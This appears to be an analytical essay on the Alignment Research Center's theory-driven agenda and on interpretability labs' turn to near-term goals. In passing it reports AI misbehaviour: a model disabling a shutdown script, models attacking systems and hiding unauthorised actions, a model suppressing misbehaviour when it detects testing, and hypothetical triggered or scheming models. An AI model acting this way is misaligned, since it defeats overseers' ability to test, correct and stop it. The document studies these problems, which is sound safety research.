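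This defence works only if facts about the data can't refer to the model. The estimator already has the model's parameters, so "discard every input on which this model misbehaves" is a short instruction. ARC could prevent this by learning the facts from the data alone. But Christiano says that the learned facts will predict "various intermediate quantities" instead of the raw data. If these include activations inside the network, ARC will again need a rule for which of them it may learn from samples and which it must deduce.

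### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 description of its research, Winer gives the fullest account of how ARC would handle real data. Deduction cannot reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so somebody has to measure it. Winer defends this apparent breach of ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates by arguing that gradient descent may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. ARC can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as it deduces what the model does with the data.

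In Winer's simplest example, x comes from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. We have T samples of x and want to estimate the average of some function f(x). The usual method applies f to every sample and averages the results. Winer's method uses the samples only to estimate the mean, then deduces the average of f for a Gaussian with that mean. The squared error falls as 1/T with both methods, but it is smaller with Winer's.

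The size of the improvement depends on f. Let the variance be 1 and the true mean 0. If f is ReLU, the squared error is about 0.34/T for the usual method and 0.25/T for Winer's, an improvement of about a quarter. The improvement is much larger for rare events. Let f be 1 when x exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, so its average is about 2.9 in ten million. Among 10,000 samples, almost certainly none will exceed 5, and the usual method will return 0. But 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, and an error of that size changes the deduced probability by only about 5%.

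This accuracy depends entirely on the distribution being Gaussian. If one input in a million came from another source and always exceeded 5, the true probability would be about four and a half times the estimate, and the 10,000 samples would almost certainly include none of these inputs. Winer accepts that the method needs a prior assumption about the form of the distribution. He suggests assuming richer distributions, such as a Gaussian passed through an image-generating network with random parameters, and thinks ARC's methods could often beat sampling in these cases too. He says ARC has spent very little time on such problems, but that in a few months they have gone from something it didn't know how to approach to a series of well-defined technical questions.

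### How far this moves the problem

Christiano's reply removes the need for a stopping rule for purely computational systems. For models trained on real data, ARC must still choose which facts about the data to learn, and he acknowledges that this is still a question of capacity allocation. He proposes learning roughly the facts that the model learned. The model learns by lowering its loss, so if ARC learns everything about the environment that helps predict the loss, ARC should have at least everything the model could have learned.

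The problem is easier in this form because machine learning is best at predicting data. The data model can treat the apple and the Moon as separate facts unless connecting them improves its predictions enough to be worth the compute. It also no longer needs to explain scheming, which is part of the neural network's computation.

The data model can still miss facts that matter for rare events. Matolcsi supposes that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the three are independent, a prompt has all of them with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If one prompt in a million had all three properties, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 125,000, and a sample of 10,000 prompts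 would probably not include an example. This correlation need not be detectable from the model's weights, because it is a fact about the people who write the prompts.

According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate only has to reflect the correlations the model itself has learned, and that nobody can do better. He finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up one of the uses of low probability estimation. A model has usually learned nothing about how often some odd prompt will trigger it, so ARC couldn't tell a developer how often that will happen. A scheming model, however, may have its own estimate of how often it will get a chance to act. But extracting that estimate would mean eliciting information the model has but withholds, which is the problem ARC started with.

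A fact about the data can also be simple and true but hold only during training. For example, Hilton's model misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. "No document comes from 2032" is a simple fact about its training data, and its good behaviour follows from that fact. An explanation based on this fact would be correct, and it would help anyone who asked what the model does when the fact no longer holds. Christiano suggests in the comments on *returning to arc* that explanations should make such questions easier to find, because one can identify the assumptions that a model's performance depends on and then violate them. That would be much better than waiting for someone to think of 2032, but ARC has no algorithm for it yet.

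Winer's distinction between the model and nature is also not always clear. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples. But a model's inputs may also come from people it has hired or from other AI systems, which gradient descent has optimised just as it optimised the model. If ARC learned about those systems only from samples, it would be trusting their observed behaviour, which its rule forbids for the model.

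This is another form of Matolcsi's worry about goals, and Christiano responds by limiting what ARC promises. He agrees that if an AI system builds another, both people and the system that built it will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC doesn't guarantee that an aligned system will solve this problem for its successors. It hopes to give automated researchers the same alignment techniques that it gives human researchers.

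In his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano worried that the whole plan might be a "shell game". In 2026 he denied that setting aside real data was one. He thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail to explain networks even in well-defined environments such as a Python interpreter, so it makes sense to attempt those first. Once ARC can explain them, he expects to be able to test his ideas about real data quickly. Until then there is no experimental evidence for or against those ideas. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

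### Whether alignment is a property of the computation

Even a full explanation and a perfect model of the data might not settle whether a model is aligned. A commenter on *returning to arc* argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. Following an instruction literally may be helpful in one case and negligent in another, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we would need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else the result affected, and whether the employee could have asked. The weights determine the computation but not which differences between computations matter to people, and a complete explanation would describe the unimportant differences as fully as the important ones.

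The commenter accepts that formal methods could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible action without confirmation. People can specify these properties in advance, but the commenter thinks they leave out most of what people care about.

ARC has done little to fill this gap. Its plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, and Winer considers the choice of this function the most neglected part of the agenda. In the version he finds most plausible, the system keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. It must not win the user's approval by manipulation, and Winer regards distinguishing real improvement from manipulated approval as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to address.

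Christiano's answer to another reader bears on the same objection. The reader asked how ARC would recognise a chess program that had decided not to play well. Christiano replied that the method would never report whether a model is "trying", because it only gives probabilities of events that somebody has specified. The program's probability of winning will be lower in games where it isn't trying, because trying is part of how it wins. For a takeover, he would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated the incident. That probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over.

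So ARC doesn't need to find alignment in the weights, but people do have to choose the events. This suits the narrower properties that the commenter accepts. An event defined by an investigation can cover more, because the investigators can judge for themselves what looks wrong. Defining events this way fails if the model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Christiano would then ask about a more drastic investigation, with every AI system shut down at the most damning moment. He thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

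To go further, ARC would also have to ask what causes people's observations. Another reader asked how anyone would know that a mechanism labelled "diamond" tracks diamonds rather than pictures of them or the habits of whoever labelled the data. In the reader's own small experiment, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations) identified a logical property well when the statements followed one template, but did little better than chance when the template changed. Christiano's idea is to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but says they are far from complete.

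## Whether to bet on theory or on empirical interpretability

ARC still has to explain very small networks before it can help with the models people use. Two of the largest interpretability teams once hoped to understand networks completely, but have turned to nearer-term goals. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's in December 2026. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 because he thought the AI safety community undervalued this type of work.

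### A plan for when other methods fail

In *returning to arc*, Christiano calls most current alignment research great work and says many people should do it. This research includes studying how training details affect a model's behaviour in new situations, building monitoring and controls that would stop a takeover attempt, and trying to detect misalignment through evaluations and partial interpretability.

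He worries that these methods could all stop working at about the same stage. Capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training. Controls would stop working once people couldn't recognise a harmful plan even when somebody pointed it out. Evaluations might still detect the problem, but developers would have no good way to fix it.

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. In that case, current research would only gain time, probably months or years, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. People would spend much of that time on immediate threats, and AI systems might still be poor at conceptual research. He therefore wants somebody to develop a new method in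 advance.

He prefers ARC's method because it doesn't depend on how training happens to generalise. Suppose one model is honest and another is honest only while it believes it is in training. Both give the same answers in training, so a loss based on those answers is the same for both and doesn't steer gradient descent towards the honest one. Researchers can adjust the training and hope that the honest one emerges. But if ARC could estimate what each model would do in conditions nobody can create in a laboratory, developers could include that estimate in the loss, and the two models would score differently.

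One reader thought Christiano was far too confident in existing methods. The reader argued that most of what developers call alignment is reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use has a real chance of scaling much further. Christiano replied that he counts such training among the existing methods, and that developers could push it much harder than they do now. If the reader is right, a new method is needed more than Christiano says, but that doesn't make ARC's method more likely to work.

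### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer. Counting smaller ways the work could help, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

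That is 2% of the risk, or 0.4 percentage points. Leaving out the smaller ways of helping, the reduction is the product of four numbers:

- the risk without ARC's work, 20%;
- the chance that ARC succeeds, 10%;
- the fraction of the risk that success would remove;
- the fraction of the chance of success that depends on ARC doing the work now.

Christiano doesn't give figures for the last two. He says success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now significantly raises the chance of success. To get 0.4 points, the two fractions must multiply to 0.2. For example, success might halve the risk, and 40% of the chance of success might depend on ARC's work now. The table shows how many percentage points ARC would remove from a 20% risk under other assumptions.

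| Chance of success | Last two fractions multiply to 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

So Christiano's arithmetic is consistent, but the result depends as much on the two numbers he leaves out as on the 10%. The 20–30% chance that existing methods break down isn't one of the four numbers, but it affects the third. If half of all takeovers would happen in cases where existing methods break down, and ARC's method helped only in those cases, complete success could remove only half the risk. The third number would be even lower if ARC is most likely to succeed where networks are easy to understand, because existing methods may also work better there.

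A reduction of 0.4 points would be large for one small organisation. If about 34 projects each independently removed 2% of the remaining risk, together they would halve it. Whether someone should join ARC also depends on what they could achieve elsewhere, and Christiano gives no figure for that. He thinks one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that existing methods may be able to scale in principle, but developers may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. A researcher who improved how developers apply them might do more good. Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding and a little into fundamentally new methods, so he is arguing that ARC should be a small part of the field.

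The estimate also includes only benefits. One reader pointed out that a compressed explanation of how an AI system performs a task might help people build more efficient systems that do the same.

Christiano adds that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. The chance of failing early reduces the expected work without changing the expected benefit. For example, a three-year programme with an even chance of clearly failing after one year would take two years on average. But Christiano doesn't say which results would count as failure by then. Explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a major success, but if ARC hasn't explained them by August 2027, it could still say that it needs more time.

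### A bridge begun at both ends

In 2025, Matolcsi gave ARC's ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano's later figure is at the bottom of that range, but it is one person's estimate of success by a deadline, so it doesn't show that ARC became less confident.

Matolcsi compared the programme to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The mathematical and empirical researchers, who studied tiny networks, were laying bricks in Liverpool. The conceptual researchers, who were working out how to use explanations that nobody had, were building the road leading off the bridge in New York. He thought most of the plan was extremely ambitious but not provably impossible, and that ARC had almost nothing to connect the two kinds of work.

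He admitted that his 0% might sound overconfident, and wrote that if he raised it only for fear of overconfidence, the stakes were so high that he would have to go back to work at ARC. This makes the figure less informative than it looks. It clearly expresses his judgement that the plan won't work, but he had a reason not to consider whether the right figure was 1% or 3%. In the table, a 1% chance is worth a tenth as much as Christiano's 10%, and even that might compare well with some other projects.

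Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed, and would have some hope for realistic models, if ARC developed one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. A method that worked on only one task would impress him less. ARC had no method of either kind when Christiano returned. Matolcsi also thought ARC had a decent chance of producing a useful technique by accident, as interpretability researchers had done before.

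Jacob Hilton's answer to Matolcsi relied less on the full plan. He thought the best argument for ARC was an intermediate goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He said such a framework would probably be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete human understanding of networks would be. This goal is easier to reach than the one Christiano gives a 10% chance, but its value is harder to estimate because Hilton doesn't say what the framework would be used for.

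### Whether independence is the right foundation

ARC published a diagram of its plans in which formal explanations supported low probability estimation and anomaly detection, which in turn supported aligned AI. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob questioned this structure in 2024. He liked much of the plan and thought independence assumptions were worth studying, but he saw no strong evidence that everything else should depend on them.

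He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from ideas related to cellular automata such as the Game of Life. One can draw a diagram in which such a theory leads to great advances in science, and cellular automata may be interesting, but neither fact is evidence that physics is built on them.

Vaintrob's more specific objection was that real networks probably work because of particular features of the world and of learning, such as rough symmetries or different behaviour at different scales. A general theory of independence might not capture these features. For example, an image network handles the random-looking texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no guess about which parts of that network an estimator should treat as independent, and Vaintrob thought a healthy research field should have at least some ideas at that level. He also argued that surprise accounting can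 score an existing explanation but doesn't show how to find one.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said he didn't think he had fully rebutted its main point. He distinguished several versions of ARC's position, from broad to narrow. He was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations rather than stories that people find convincing, and he thought judging explanations by an information-theoretic standard was promising. He considered the narrowest version probably too specific and said that, in hindsight, ARC had focused on it too much. He also accepted that many outsiders would group ARC with Wolfram, though he hoped ARC's claims were less overstated.

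Vaintrob agreed that people probably won't be able to follow a full account of an advanced AI system, but he disagreed about how researchers discover the right mathematics. Physicists first observed that very different physical systems can behave alike on a large scale. Lev Landau and others then identified a broad class of systems for which one can ignore most small-scale detail, and the modern theory grew from there. Vaintrob thought they would have made little progress if they had started by trying to analyse every possible magnet.

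This directly challenges how ARC works. ARC usually assumes the worst about how future AI systems will behave and looks for methods that would work anyway. Researchers who take this approach worry that any assumption about networks will fail once developers train against it. Vaintrob replied that some assumptions still hold after small changes to a system and fail visibly after large ones. A theory of networks close to those people train could use such assumptions and might be much simpler than a theory of all networks.

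ARC has since come closer to what Vaintrob asked for. It tests estimators against sampling on actual networks, and its public contest showed that its methods worked much worse on deep networks than on wide ones. But the matching sampling principle still covers every possible setting of the parameters, ARC's successful estimators assume random weights, and none of this work has yet answered the question about the cat's fur.

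### Two laboratories turn to nearer goals

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up hope of complete understanding before the team announced its change of approach. In 2025 he told Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that matter for AI safety and measures progress on tasks it can test with today's models.

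The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry corresponds to a concept people recognise. The team measured how well the rewritten activations preserved the model's performance, and improved that score. But it didn't know how good the score had to be or what a better score would let anyone do. Larger dictionaries kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the error showed no sign of disappearing.

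The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. Contrary to its expectations, a classifier built from dictionary entries mostly didn't hold up better on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has learned facts about a particular person or thing. The team decided that this didn't justify the effort the field was putting into autoencoders.

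Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues concede that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they doubt that this happened.

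The team did not always need to look inside a model to explain its behavior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team kept its long-term aim for longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the laboratory needs help now. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking. Reading a model's written reasoning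 is also becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary English, then turns the description back into activations to check how much it preserved. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

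### Whether the change counts against ARC

A commenter on Leo Gao's *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, which defends ambitious interpretability, argues that no person can fully understand an AI system, because reality is very detailed, AI systems contain much of that detail, and no one can hold all of it in mind. The commenter takes full understanding to mean that a person can answer any question about the system without handing the question to another system. ARC intends to hand every question to an estimator, so the objection doesn't apply to its approach.

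The same difference affects how far DeepMind's experience applies to ARC. Nanda and colleagues believe that networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team's successes came from the clear structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained. ARC can't leave it unexplained, because a rare catastrophe might depend on the messy part. But messiness is a smaller problem for ARC than for a human reader, because nobody has to understand π.

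Some of the other obstacles that DeepMind lists would affect ARC too. Modern models act over many steps, sample words at random and call outside tools, which makes the computation much more complicated. But ARC may avoid the problem of self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a model to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. An algorithm that works out the behaviour from the weights doesn't need that experiment.

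So the two laboratories' change of direction is good evidence that people can't yet fully understand large models with the tools they have tried, but weaker evidence that no algorithm could. ARC's own failure to explain a network with 432 parameters is stronger evidence against its programme. Still, Christiano says ambitious interpretability is quite similar to ARC's agenda and that people should analyse the two in the same way, so he can't treat ambitious interpretability's disappointments as irrelevant.

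Some researchers also think the laboratories gave up too early. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, disputes reports that the ambitious programme is dead, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately describe what a network does, including in networks where most connections are absent. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge some progress on models designed to be understandable, but they see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the largest models.

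In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about ordinary networks. He studied neurons in image and language models at the interpretability company Goodfire, and concludes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire, including that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one model's loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters cautions that nobody knows whether the techniques work on laboratories' unpublished designs.

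If Cammarata is right, finding a good starting point for an explanation may be easier than many people feared, which would help both ARC and human interpreters. But knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from predicting what they all do together, and a 2.9% rise in loss may not be small for ARC's purposes. If doubling the computation used in training lowered the loss by 3%, removing those activations would undo roughly one doubling. The average loss is also almost no guide to behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs.

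The laboratories' change of direction leaves a gap that ARC hopes to fill. A monitor that reads activations can warn about a dangerous input when it arrives, but it doesn't estimate how often such inputs will cause harm. Simple methods can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction associated with being tested, which gave them some idea of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave when it believed nobody was testing it, a condition that ordinary tests had failed to create. They could do this because they already suspected what the model was reacting to, whereas ARC wants an estimate that includes triggers nobody has thought of.

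### What counts as progress

Hilton told Vaintrob in 2024 that interpretability had "yielded very little in the way of beating baselines at downstream tasks". He meant that simpler methods usually did practical tasks at least as well, and he used this to argue for a more mathematical approach. DeepMind's team later judged its own field similarly, but concluded instead that researchers should work more directly on practical tasks.

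Vaintrob thought the test was too demanding for a young science. By that standard, he said, Darwin would have had no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. He preferred to ask whether researchers had learned something true about how networks work, and he thought they clearly had. Another participant, less impressed, said that if a model's parts were replaced with explanations written by people, the result would be only as good as a model trained with approximately 0% of the original computation. That supports ARC's claim that partial explanations leave out nearly everything, but ARC has no explanation of a language model that would score any better.

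The two sides also argued about this in the comments under the DeepMind post. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful, and thought that asking for practical benefits within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. Another commenter agreed, and added that searching for a new paradigm might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time. Nanda and colleagues think some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do.

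A practical test can favour the wrong work. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, points out that methods which look inside a model take more resources to use, but people judge them against less demanding methods that don't. The methods that win this comparison survive, whether or not they add to understanding. The critique says that text descriptions of activations fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had.

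ARC has an objective test, which is whether its method beats sampling. This is better than the score that misled DeepMind's team, because it is clear what beating sampling means. But Nanda and colleagues want the test to resemble the final problem, and they warn against toy models, whose peculiarities may not carry over to large ones. Beating sampling on a wide random network is progress on ARC's own problem, but whether it is progress towards safer AI depends on the step from random to trained networks, which ARC hasn't made.

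### How much time is left, and who will do the work

Nanda's team at DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI is two to five years away. Christiano is also in a hurry, so they disagree about more than timelines. Nanda's team waits for better models before studying some problems, because today's models are too different from the ones it worries about. Christiano thinks people already know enough about the problem to start. He thinks a model that hacks into another company to get a reward differs from one that would try to take over a government mainly in how capable it is, so watching more failures is unlikely to suggest the solution.

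If he is right, working on theory now loses little by ignoring future models. But he may underestimate how much designs can change. A reader asked whether ARC's approach would still work for AI systems that keep learning after release. The train-and-explain conjecture assumes that training ends before anyone uses the explanation. If a system never stops learning, the explaining algorithm would have to keep running too.

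The choice depends more on help from AI when less time is left. Christiano says language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring somebody to lead that effort. Precisely stated problems suit these models. An AI system can propose thousands of estimators, measure each one's error, and keep the best without asking a person whether they look insightful. The OpenAI model that refuted ARC's conjecture about cumulative squared error had a mathematical statement to work on, whereas nobody could have stated Vaintrob's question about the cat's fur mathematically.

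However, the most important part of ARC's programme is still imprecise, because nobody has defined "mechanistic". Without a definition, an AI system searching for the lowest error might return a clever form of sampling. The best entries in ARC's contest on deep random networks relied mainly on sampling. Defining the term is also the kind of conceptual work that Christiano expects AI systems to do poorly for some time. ARC's researchers may therefore do more good by stating problems than by solving them. Hilton and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the person-year they spent on the refuted conjecture.

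Experimental researchers can also use AI assistance. Nanda and colleagues already have AI agents run some investigations, and Cammarata recommends using agents to test explanations of neurons on a large scale. Experimental results are harder to check automatically, because somebody has to decide whether a description of a neuron is right, but they concern the models people are worried about. AI assistance gives ARC a clear advantage only once ARC has a problem whose solution would be easy to check and would apply to trained networks. Estimating the accuracy of the AlgZoo networks comes close, since anyone can measure the error and the computation used, though people would still have to judge whether a winning method was mechanistic.
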